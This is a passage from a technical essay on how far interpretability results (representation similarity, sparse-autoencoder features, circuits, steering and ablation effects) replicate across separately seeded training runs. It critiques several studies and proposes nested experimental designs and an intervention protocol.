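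Mehrer and colleagues then showed each network 1,000 test images, 100 from each category, and compared the resulting 499,500 pairwise distances for every pair of networks. They report the shared variance, the square of the correlation between two tables of distances. Shared variance was high in the first layer and fell with depth, to 44% in All-CNN-C and 71% in All-CNN-7. For ten copies of the larger AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, it fell to 62% in one of the later layers and was 84% in the layer before the output. In the CIFAR-10 networks, changing the seed lowered agreement about as much as training on a separate set of images from the same categories.

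The networks differed mostly in how they placed individual images, such as two photographs of dogs, relative to each other. They placed whole categories, such as dogs and trucks, much more consistently. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category in the last layer of All-CNN-C and compared the distances between these ten centres across networks, they found 88% shared variance. Averaging alone doesn't explain this, because the distances between the centres of randomly chosen groups of images were significantly less consistent.

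Training pushed these networks to separate the ten categories but did not constrain the distance between the representations of two dogs. A concept that matches a distinction the training task requires is therefore more likely to recur in the same arrangement across seeds than a finer distinction the model can make in many ways. Language models are not trained to label medical text, but recognising it helps them predict the next word, so the medical concept probably falls between these two cases.

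*Visual perception of liquids* (van Assen, Nishida and Fleming, 2020), a much larger study, found closer agreement. The researchers trained a network to judge a liquid's viscosity from short computer-generated videos, and repeated the training 100 times with new initial weights and a new video order. Average CKA between the networks was just below 1.0 in the first of four layers and 0.90 in the last.

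Some of the gap between 0.90 and 44% comes from the way the two groups report similarity. Shared variance is a squared correlation, so 44% corresponds to a correlation of 0.66. The choice of distance also matters a lot. Mehrer and colleagues' main measure was correlation distance, which compares the pattern of activations across units after subtracting each pattern's own average. Like LayerNorm, this treats one direction differently from the others, so a rotation can change it. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the last layer of All-CNN-C had a shared variance of 74%, or a correlation of 0.86. That is not far from 0.90, although a CKA and a correlation of distances still aren't the same thing. (Mehrer and colleagues caution that Euclidean distance also reflects how strongly a network responds overall, which can hide finer differences.)

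Training time may also have contributed. The liquid networks trained for 30 passes through their data, compared with 350 for All-CNN-C, because longer training made the liquid networks worse at predicting human judgements. The All-CNN-C networks agreed most after the first pass and diverged until about the fiftieth. Across training, their agreement fell as their accuracy rose (r = −0.91). The liquid networks were also shallower, with four layers instead of nine, and agreement fell with depth in both studies.

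The tasks also differ. Viscosity is a single quantity that runs from thin to thick, so it may leave a network less freedom than ten unordered categories do. But van Assen and colleagues could shrink their last layer from 4,096 units to 15 with practically no loss of accuracy, and the large version also contained a lot of information about the type of scene. If such spare capacity were enough to make replicates diverge, these networks should have diverged more than they did. Data order can't explain the difference either, because it varied only in the study that found more agreement. Mehrer and colleagues have published their networks, so computing CKA on them would show how much of the difference remains when the measure is the same.

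Good performance doesn't determine the distances within a layer, partly because later weights can compensate for changes to them. If a network's output is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, the output weights can undo any invertible linear map of that layer, even one that stretches it and changes every distance. Paired matrices can do the same inside an attention head.

Shi and colleagues prove that in a linear autoencoder, a very simple network, the starting weights determine how much stretching remains after training with idealised gradient descent, so two runs almost never reach a CKA of exactly 1, however much data they have. Weight decay removes this dependence on the starting weights. This explanation is consistent with Mehrer and colleagues' use of very weak weight decay, and with the finding that AdamW made attention heads more stable. But Shi and colleagues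 also report that several of their predictions failed in trained networks that don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Random rotations between Pythia runs

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a May 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Jordan McCann applied Procrustes alignment to nine seeds of the language model Pythia-70m, with seed 1 as the anchor run. McCann trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at seven depths and tested whether an SAE from the anchor run could reconstruct another run's activations.

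Without a rotation, the SAE mostly could not reconstruct the activations. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Its average ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the depth, and was negative from the output of layer 2 onwards. After a Procrustes rotation fitted on one batch of text, the same SAE reached 0.85 to 0.99.

The pattern was similar in a 104,448-parameter transformer that McCann trained to track nested brackets. One group of five seeds shared input and output weights, and another group of five shared nothing. In both groups, explained variance inside the network was negative before the rotation and above 0.96 after it.

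McCann also argues that the rotations are completely random, as if drawn uniformly from all possible rotations. The distance between R and the identity matrix averaged 31.99, close to the √(2·512) = 32 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The eigenvalues of the 56 rotations were indistinguishable from those of random ones. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, McCann names the randomness claim as one of those that most need scrutiny.

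The result is plausible, since initial weights usually come from a distribution with no preferred direction, and each run would keep the arbitrary orientation it started with. But the tests are weaker than they look. The distance only shows that the diagonal entries of R add up to roughly zero, which is also true of many highly structured matrices. The eigenvalue test can miss structure too, because a large random permutation of the coordinates would also have eigenvalues spread almost evenly, although McCann separately checked that no permutation comes unusually close to R. Such tests could easily miss a small preference for certain axes, like the one that makes them "partially canonical".

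The coordinates also rotate within a single run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of seed 1, the distance was 16.81 at the one layer tested. This corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.72 between a coordinate's axis at the two steps, compared with about zero between seeds. A direction found in an early checkpoint may therefore need its own rotation before it works in the final model.

### What the rotation restores

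One of McCann's controls suggests that successful reconstruction does not prove that two runs share their features. McCann fed the tiny transformer's SAEs random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The noise contained no features, yet explained variance was between 0.94 and 0.98 inside the network. McCann uses this result to show how badly the unrotated transfer failed, but it also means that an SAE can reconstruct almost anything with the right covariance. The rotation brings the two runs' covariances closer together, so it could restore reconstruction even if the individual features differed.

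The activity of individual features is better evidence, and it showed a partial recovery. After the rotation, the share of features whose activity correlated above 0.5 between two Pythia runs rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the depth. The rotation clearly recovers something specific, but more than half of the features still don't reach 0.5 at most of the depths.

Parts of the network agreed less well across seeds than the geometry did. In the tiny transformer, McCann searched for the closest alignment between the replicates' weights and the anchor run's, then used the effects of removing each of ten components in the anchor run to predict the effects in the replicates. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, far below the 0.99 target McCann had set in advance.

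The steering results are the hardest to interpret. McCann computed mean differences in layer 3 of the anchor run for sentiment, the size of numbers and a choice between names, using 20 sentences per class, and added them to other Pythia runs without rotating them. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, these vectors changed the other runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the anchor run's. The divergence can't be negative and measures only how much the predictions changed, so it doesn't show whether a push towards positive sentiment made the text more negative. McCann nevertheless calls this "inverted" transfer, and the LessWrong post describes such directions as steering the opposite way.

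An unrotated vector is close to a random direction in a run with randomly rotated coordinates, so a large, unspecific disturbance isn't surprising. McCann reports no comparison with random directions of the same length and no results for rotated steering vectors. The preprint's abstract says that the rotation transfers steering vectors, but the LessWrong post lists an improvement from rotating them as a prediction.

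The tiny transformer gave more varied results. A direction for nesting depth, which the shared output weights held fixed, worked almost equally well in the other runs (1.02 times the anchor run's effect at one strength). Another direction needed about four times the strength for a similar effect in the other runs. At low strength, a third had no effect in the anchor run but lowered accuracy by 18 points in the others.

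### Dictionaries that match too well

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia run and matched the dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their directions, without any rotation. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of the features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. According to McCann, the SAEs' outgoing directions agree across runs, and only the part that reads the activations is in the wrong coordinates.

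It's difficult to see how this could be true. An SAE's outgoing directions have to add up to the activations of the run it was trained on, so if those activations are rotated, the directions should be rotated with them. The cosine between a direction and a randomly rotated copy of itself varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. McCann's smaller dictionaries have 4,096 features, and the largest of 4,096 such cosines is about 0.16. So if the runs' coordinates are randomly rotated, the matched cosines should be near 0.16 even when the two runs have learned exactly the same features.

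A shared starting point would explain the high values. An SAE's dictionary usually begins as a set of random directions. If McCann used the same analysis seed for every SAE, all the dictionaries began with the same 4,096 directions, whatever model they were then trained on. If training moves each direction until its cosine with its starting point is c, and the movements in two runs are unrelated, the cosine between the two trained directions is about c². A value of 0.92 requires c to be about 0.96, so each direction has turned only about 16 degrees.

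SAEs can behave this way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an SAE whose reconstruction stopped improving early in training, while its directions were still close to their random starting points. Even if directions moved as far as c = 0.8, two dictionaries with the same starting point would still have a cosine of 0.64, which exceeds McCann's matching threshold of 0.5. McCann trained and evaluated the Pythia SAEs on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens, so rarely active features would have had little opportunity to move.

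The preprint doesn't state the SAEs' starting weights or seed, so this remains a suspicion. A simple test, using the code McCann has released, would be to rotate one dictionary by R and match the two again. The cosines should stay high or rise if the runs share features, but drop to about 0.16 if the match comes from a common start. Training each SAE from a different analysis seed would also test this.

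The unrotated SAEs' failure and their recovery after Procrustes alignment were both measured using only the anchor run's SAE, so neither result depends on the answer. But until someone runs the test, the cosines above 0.9 shouldn't count as evidence that the nine runs learned the same features.

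## Does the variation come from the model or from the analysis?

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on each of several replicates and finds a particular medical feature in only some of the SAEs. The other models may lack the feature, or their SAEs may have missed it. To tell which, the researcher has to know how often an SAE misses the feature in a model that has it.

The analysis seed is separate from the model seed. It fixes the random choices made in running the tool used to find the concept, such as an SAE's starting weights or the sample of prompts in a circuit search. Results described as stable across seeds often come from changing only the analysis seed and keeping one trained model. This is a useful check of the tool, but it can't show whether the result would hold if the model were retrained.

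Some tools add little randomness. A mean difference has no starting weights, and a logistic-regression probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so only the choice of passages can vary. SAEs are much less predictable because their training can end in many different solutions.

### The nested design

In a nested design, a researcher trains several models and runs the analysis several times on each. Take four replicates with three SAEs each. In every SAE, the researcher picks the feature that best fits medical text, removes it from the model's activations and records how much the loss on medical text rises. The results (invented for this example) might be:

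| | First SAE | Second SAE | Third SAE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anchor run** | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| **Replicate B** | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| **Replicate C** | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| **Replicate D** | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Each value is a sum of three parts,

yᵢⱼ = μ + mᵢ + aᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall mean, mᵢ is what all analyses of model i have in common, and aᵢⱼ is what the j-th analysis of that model adds. The variance within each row is 0.0004, so the analysis seed produces a standard deviation of 0.02. The four row means have a variance of 0.00353. Part of this still comes from the analysis, since an average of three noisy values is itself a little noisy. Subtracting that part leaves the variance due to the model seed:

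0.00353 − 0.0004/3 = 0.0034.

This is a standard deviation of about 0.058. The model seed accounts for 0.0034 out of 0.0038, or 89% of the total variance.

Someone who reseeded only the SAE on the anchor run would report an effect of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The effect in replicate B is 0.14, which is seven of those standard deviations lower.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose that every row contained 0.13, 0.21 and 0.29 in some order. All four models would then have a mean of 0.21, and there would be no sign of a difference between them. But a study with one SAE per model would typically see a standard deviation of about 0.08 and might well blame the models. (The formula gives −0.0021 for the model variance here, which counts as zero.)

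Two analyses per model are enough to separate variation between models from variation between analyses, and it's usually better to add models than analyses. In the first example, the overall mean has a standard error of 0.0297. Training a hundred SAEs per model would lower this only to 0.0292, while using six models with two SAEs each, which keeps the total at twelve SAEs, would lower it to 0.0245.

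Each of the twelve SAEs should start from a different seed, because a shared starting point may have caused false matches in McCann's comparison of Pythia runs.

### Two dictionaries from one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the analysis seed matters for SAEs. They trained two SAEs on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the starting weights.

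An SAE computes

z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ) and ĥ = W_d z + b_d,

where h is the layer's activation vector, z lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of Wₑ), which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector (a column of W_d), which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most of the activities to zero. In the TopK SAEs used here, it keeps only the k largest.

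Paulo and Belrose paired the features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the share was 30%.

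A blog post from EleutherAI, where both researchers work, gives 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia experiment. It isn't clear why the figures differ, but the difference suggests that even the figure for one pair of dictionaries is uncertain by about ten points.

Even with nine SAEs on the same layer, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. Its paired feature in another dictionary responded to characters embedded in longer words, and their cosine similarity was only 0.10. So a feature that is easy to interpret can still depend on the SAE's seed.

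Agreement across seeds also depended on the SAE's settings. It was lower with larger dictionaries and when more features could be active at once, and higher with longer training. An older type of SAE, which uses ReLU and a penalty on total activity, agreed more than TopK, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on such SAEs, with smaller dictionaries for GPT-2, found more than 90% of features shared.

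A researcher who cares about one concept needs to know how often that particular feature comes back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this by training 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of one GPT-2 model, each with 16,384 features. The reappearance rate of feature i is

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95,

where Xᵢ is the number of other SAEs that contain a feature whose decoder vector has a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of feature i. The average rate was about 0.75. However, few features were close to the average. Many came back in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group came back in almost none.

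It makes sense to measure this rate for the medical feature on the anchor run before looking at any replicate. If 19 of 20 new SAEs on the anchor run contain the feature, its absence from a replicate's SAE needs an explanation. If only 15 of 20 do, its absence is weak evidence that the replicate differs from the anchor run. At a rate of 0.75, even if four replicates were exact copies of the anchor run and each had one SAE, the feature would appear in all four SAEs only 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

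### Larger dictionaries agree less

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the clearest figures on how replication varies with dictionary size. They trained SAEs on embeddings from Google's Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. At each of three dictionary sizes, they compared two SAEs with different seeds and matched decoder vectors one-to-one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found matches for 91.8% of features in dictionaries of 512, 87.0% in those of 4,096 and 54.5% in those of 32,768.

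The number of matched features still rose, from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. The larger dictionaries therefore contained many more reproducible features, but the number of seed-dependent features grew faster.

Peng and colleagues have a theory that predicts something like this. They assume that the model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and they prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary of m features recovers every atomic feature i for which

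pᵢ ≥ C · T(m).

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atomic features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. The theorem therefore covers common features but not rare ones. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unshared features that were active more often than features shared by all nine SAEs.

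A change in k may also have contributed to the fall to 54.5%. Peng and colleagues used k = 32 for the two smaller sizes but k = 64 for the largest, and Paulo and Belrose had found that raising k reduces agreement. From 512 to 4,096 features, with k unchanged, the share fell by only about five points. Changing k can make a big difference. When Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512 features with k = 32 and k = 128, only 76.0% of the features matched. Separating the effect of k from that of dictionary size would require a pair of large dictionaries with k = 32. Peng and colleagues also compared only one pair of seeds at each size.

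Reseeding barely changed the share of features that had a match in every larger dictionary. It was 72.6% in one dictionary of 4,096 features and 72.7% in a dictionary with another seed. So a claim about how many features persist can be much more reliable than a claim about any one of them.

Very small dictionaries are the easiest to reproduce. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained an SAE with 15 features on ORZ-7B, a language model trained to reason step by step. They used the average activation of each sentence, so the features sort sentences into kinds of reasoning. Across the ten pairs of SAEs from five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched.

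Venhoff and colleagues conclude that their categories mainly reflect the geometry of the activations, not the SAE's seed. This is reasonable, but those activations all come from one trained model. An ORZ-7B trained from a new seed could have a different activation geometry, and five SAEs trained on its activations might agree just as well on a different set of categories.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

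| Model | Features in the dictionary | What counts as a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Same rule | 30% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Any decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Gemini embeddings | 512; 4,096; 32,768 | One-to-one, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 91.8%; 87.0%; 54.5% |
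| ORZ-7B | 15 | One-to-one, cosine above 0.7 | 93.3% |

The Pythia figure in this table comes from a stricter rule than the GPT-2 figure, because it requires agreement between encoders as well as decoders. The dictionaries also differ in size, sparsity and training, all of which affect the result, so the table doesn't establish that GPT-2's features are more stable than Pythia's.

Allowing several features to share the same match makes little difference by comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same set of matched features when they switched to one-to-one matching, and Paulo and Belrose also found almost no difference.

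The threshold matters more. At a cosine of 0.7, the angle between two vectors is about 46 degrees and each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length, so two features can count as shared even though half of each is different. But unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have cosines near zero, so a pair at 0.6 almost certainly has something in common and still falls below the 0.7 threshold.

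The EleutherAI post justifies its threshold of 0.7 by reporting that it excluded over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder partners disagreed. That result comes from one pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M. Peng and colleagues then used the same threshold for Gemini embeddings, and Venhoff and colleagues used it for ORZ-7B, but a different threshold might separate good matches from bad ones in those cases.

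The choice of threshold also matters in Peng and colleagues' comparison of the Gemini dictionary with one from a different embedding model, Nemotron. Each dictionary has 131,072 features. About 11,000 features (8%) matched at an activation correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) matched at 0.5. These are different models, not replicates, and a correlation of activations isn't a cosine of directions. Reporting the share of matches at several thresholds would make such results easier to compare.

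### Where the missing features go

A feature can fail to match without any information being lost. Suppose that one SAE has features along the three coordinate axes, and that another has these three instead:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

No feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other. The two SAEs therefore share no features at a threshold of 0.7 but all of them at 0.6. Yet both sets span the same space. For example, the first axis is 2/3 of the first vector minus 1/3 of the second plus 2/3 of the third.

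Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. They called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. The decoder vectors of unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the layer's, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions of this smaller space in one SAE also described the unstable features of other SAEs well. So the SAEs seem to find a similar space but divide it into different features.

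However, this result needs a baseline. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length, so two SAEs would overlap substantially even if they were unrelated. Only agreement beyond that level is evidence of a shared region.

Unstable features also contributed little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either stable features or four times as many unstable ones from the SAE's reconstruction, to make up for the unstable features' weaker activity. Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly affected the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

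These are averages over general text, so they could hide a feature that matters a lot in a few medical passages. Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions of unstable features and 32.0% of those of stable ones. So a feature for medical topics is probably a better candidate for replication than one that responds to the word ending "-itis".

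If the medical feature is unstable, the researcher can test whether a group of features in the new SAE spans its direction. The researcher can also try to make the dictionary more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized new SAEs with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. This method can reduce the variation due to the analysis, but not the variation between models.

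### Repeated circuit searches and different hardware

The same ambiguity affects studies of circuits. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that distinguish living agents from things. They used pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", where the next word should name a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", where it should name a thing or event. Their search estimates how much each connection in the model contributes to the difference and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

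To test the circuits' reliability, the search was repeated with seeds 0, 1 and 42, each of which drew a different set of prompts. The circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0, where overlap is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 connections with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89 of them.

This shows that the circuit doesn't depend much on which prompts the search uses, as long as they come from the same dataset, where every prompt follows one sentence template. It doesn't show how much the circuit would vary between training runs, because the study covered only one trained network from each of four model families. The circuit in Qwen 3 4B contained only 1.74% of the model's connections, compared with between 7% and 13% in the other three models. Without replicates, we can't tell whether that gap is typical of the architectures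 or specific to these training runs.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to language models. The pathways are inactive on ordinary prompts but can become active when a researcher intervenes on the model's activations. Liu and Chen then tested methods for detecting interventions that gave the right answer only because of such a pathway. Each seed changed how they split the prompts, which pathways they added and where the search for an intervention direction started, but again not the pretrained model.

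They also reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU with the same code and the same seed. Among successful interventions, the AUROC of one detection method fell from 0.72 to 0.51, which is close to chance. The scores of the other five methods changed by 0.04 to 0.11.

The scores changed partly because the rerun produced different interventions to score. On the original GPU, 246 of 1,024 successful interventions depended on a planted pathway, compared with 66 of 853 on the new one. Liu and Chen attribute the differences to matrix decompositions and direction searches that gave different results on the two machines. When they scored all interventions instead of only the successful ones, no method's score changed by more than 0.05.

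Reusing an analysis seed doesn't guarantee the same result. Before attributing a difference to any seed, it's worth repeating one analysis with only the hardware changed. If the result moves by 0.2, a difference of 0.1 between two replicates is little evidence of a seed effect. Averaging over many configurations also helps, and Liu and Chen do this for their main results.

### Dictionaries from separately trained models

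The universality analysis in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) compared features from two one-layer transformers trained from different seeds, with a dictionary learned on each. It measured similarity by how strongly the features' activations correlated on the same text. Most features had similar counterparts in the other model, and the dictionaries resembled each other more than they resembled their own models' neurons.

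Finding the same feature in separate dictionaries trained on models with different seeds is better evidence of replication than finding it in any number of dictionaries trained on one model, because the feature has recurred despite changes to both the model and the dictionary. If a feature doesn't recur, one dictionary per model isn't enough to tell which change was responsible. The models were also tiny, and two are too few to show how much replicates vary.

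Much of the later work that Gerasimov and colleagues review addresses other questions, such as how to make SAEs more stable on a single model or how to match features between layers or architectures. McCann's dictionaries for nine Pythia runs come closer to the original question, though the doubt about their starting points remains.

Public dictionaries can share a starting point too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They think this probably contributed to the good results of a study that matched Gemma features between neighbouring layers. Anyone using public dictionaries to compare models should therefore check how the dictionaries were initialised.

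PolyPythias makes a full nested study feasible at small model sizes. A researcher could train two SAEs on each of the ten Pythia-160M runs, giving twenty dictionaries, each with its own seed. They could then match features by activation correlation, first between the two dictionaries of each run and then between runs. Suppose 60% of features match within a run and 50% match between runs. A researcher who trained only one SAE per run would find that half of the features fail to replicate, although 40% of all features fail to match even when the model stays the same. Only the remaining ten percentage points would be evidence that the models differ.

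## Does the intervention have the same effect in every run?

Even if every replicate has a unit for medical text that closely matches the one in the anchor run, the replicates may depend on that unit to different degrees. A researcher can test this by removing, replacing or amplifying the unit in each run and measuring how much the model's output changes. This change, called the intervention effect, could be a rise in the loss on medical text or a fall in accuracy on a task.

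There are two ways to choose the part to intervene on in a replicate. The researcher can rerun the same localisation procedure from scratch, which tests whether the replicate has any part with this effect, or use the closest match to the anchor run's part, which tests whether the corresponding part has the effect. It's worth doing both.

### A protocol in six steps

1. Fix the localisation procedure on the anchor run, including the texts, the layers to search, the threshold and the strength of the intervention.
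2. Rerun it unchanged in every replicate.
3. Separately, carry the anchor run's part across by matching, without using the concept's labels.
4. Intervene on both parts, using inputs that played no role in locating or matching them.
5. Intervene in the same way on random parts of equal number, layer and size.
6. Count every run in which the procedure located nothing as a failure.

The second step rules out adjusting the threshold for each run. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by attending to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. The procedure selected heads whose attention to that position was at least 50 times what it would be if spread evenly over all tokens. Xu chose this threshold on Pythia 410M and used it on three larger models. In Pythia 1B it selected three heads, and removing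 them lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens from 4.05% to 0.25%. A threshold of 30 would have selected six heads, and removing them would have lowered accuracy to 0.05%. A fixed threshold can therefore miss part of a circuit. But if a researcher picks whichever threshold gives the largest effect in each run, almost every run will seem to have a circuit.

The sixth step matters because averages usually leave out the runs where there was nothing to remove. Suppose the procedure finds a medical unit in seven of ten runs, and deleting it raises the loss on medical text by 0.20 on average. Reporting only the 0.20 leaves out the three runs where the procedure found no unit. If those runs count as zero, the average is 0.14. The clearest report gives both the 0.20 average and the number of runs it comes from, seven of ten.

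How to rerun an intervention depends on how the part was found. Lakretz and colleagues' "number units" are single units in a recurrent language model, and removing them makes the model worse at matching a verb to a distant singular or plural subject. A rerun would remove each unit of a retrained network in turn, because the unit at the original index is no more likely than any other to have the same role. OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" is a single unit in another recurrent model that tracks whether a review is positive. A rerun for this unit would refit the classifier used to find it, then hold the newly found unit at high and low values and check whether the generated reviews change in tone.

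### When the two tests disagree

| | Carried-over part has the effect | Carried-over part lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rerun finds a part with the effect** | The concept probably has corresponding parts in both runs | The replicate uses a different part, or the matching failed |
| **Rerun finds no such part** | The procedure missed the part, or almost any part would have had the effect | The concept is absent or spread out, or other parts make up for the removed one |

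If the intervention works in the replicate only on a part located afresh there, and not on the part matched from the anchor run, the researcher can still claim that every run has such a part, but not that it's the same part. Before concluding that the runs differ, the researcher should check the quality of the match on fresh inputs. It also helps to carry the replicate's newly located part back to the anchor run and intervene there. If the matches are good and neither part works in the other run, the two runs probably use different parts for the same job.

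If only the carried-over part works, the localisation procedure is the first thing to check. The part may have fallen just short of the threshold, or an SAE may have missed the feature because of the SAE's own random seed. The intervention might also damage the model wherever it is applied, which the random controls test for.

Xu's experiments with small models show how much depends on the details. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on simple stories, some of which stated a secret code and later asked for it. For each attention head, Xu collected the output at the question for 2,000 examples and computed the participation ratio,

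PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the table of outputs. The ratio is roughly the number of directions in which a head's output varies. It's 1 if the output always points the same way, and it rises when the output starts to depend on the code. The heads whose ratio changed most during training became the candidates.

In seed 42, the candidates were four heads in the first layer. In each of the other five seeds, they were four to six heads in the last three layers. (The procedure wasn't quite the same in every run. Xu left out a head in seed 42 whose ratio had changed by 12, but accepted heads in two other seeds with changes of 9 to 11.)

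Xu then removed the heads of seeds 42 and 271 in both models and measured the accuracy of the recalled code:

| Heads removed | Seed 42, step 4,000 | Seed 271, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.526 |
| Seed 42's four heads (first layer) | 0.151 | 0.251 |
| Seed 271's four heads (last two layers) | 0.838 | 0.273 |
| Four random heads in the last two layers | 0.844 | 0.518 |

The rerun worked in both seeds, because each model got much worse without its own heads. But the effect was larger in seed 42, which lost 82% of its accuracy, than in seed 271, which lost 48%. Some of this difference could come from the stage of training, since seed 271 was still getting almost half of the codes wrong when Xu tested it.

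In the other comparison, Xu removed the heads with the same layer and number instead of matching heads between the seeds, so it doesn't really test whether the effect carries over. Heads within a layer can come in any order, so this amounts to removing four random heads from that layer. Removing the heads with seed 271's numbers from seed 42 had no effect, as expected. But removing the heads with seed 42's numbers from seed 271 did as much damage as removing seed 271's own heads.

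Xu concludes that both seeds use the same four first-layer heads. That would be quite a coincidence, since there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16. It seems more likely that seed 271 depends on its first layer in general, and that removing almost any four heads there would do similar damage. Removing other first-layer heads from seed 271 would test this. Xu reports that control for seed 42, where accuracy stayed at 0.847, but the random heads in seed 271 came from the last two layers. (The caption of one figure also contradicts these results, since it describes heads taken from another seed as having no effect.)

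### Giving every run the same dose

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, and a vector of the same length can have a large effect in one run and a small one in another. Suppose the average medical and non-medical passages are 4 units apart along the concept's direction in the anchor run and 10 units apart in a replicate. Adding a vector of length 4 along that direction moves an average non-medical passage to the medical average in the anchor run, but only 40% of the way there in the replicate. The replicate would seem less sensitive to the concept even if both runs used the concept in the same way.

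To correct for this, the researcher can measure the dose in units of each run's own gap:

h′ = h + α · g · v.

Here h is the activation vector, v is the unit vector in the concept's direction in that run, g is the gap between the two averages along v, and α is the dose that all runs share. With α = 1, the push is 4 in the anchor run and 10 in the replicate. Procrustes alignment rotates a vector into another run's space without changing its length, so the vector still needs this rescaling. The gap is a more reliable unit than the average length of a run's activations, which a few coordinates with extreme values can dominate.

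Comparing replicates at a single intervention strength is not enough, even after rescaling. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) steered a game-playing network at several strengths and found that very weak and very strong interventions succeeded less often. They suggest that a weak intervention barely changes what the network represents, while a strong one moves its activations outside the range they took during training. If one replicate responds best at strength α = 1 and another at α = 2, a researcher who compares them only at α = 1 would find a difference that mostly disappears when comparing the full curves of effect against strength.

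The effect measure also needs to show whether predictions shift toward the concept. McCann's unrotated steering vectors changed the predictions of other Pythia runs a lot, but the measure didn't show whether the changes were related to the concept. For the medical direction, the researcher could measure how much the intervention raises the total probability of a fixed list of medical words.

Ablation can also have different effects in different runs. Setting a unit to zero removes its average activation as well as its variation, so it changes the activation much more in a run where the unit averages 5 than in one where it averages 0.2. Replacing the activation with its average in that run removes only the variation. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead erased a group of units' memory of earlier steps in a network that has a memory.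 They let the network recompute the units' activations from the current input, which kept the activations closer to those that occurred in training.

### Parts that cover for each other

Removing part of a model may do little damage because other parts do the same job or take over when it's gone. One circuit in GPT-2 small includes attention heads called "backup name movers", which become more active when researchers remove the main name movers.

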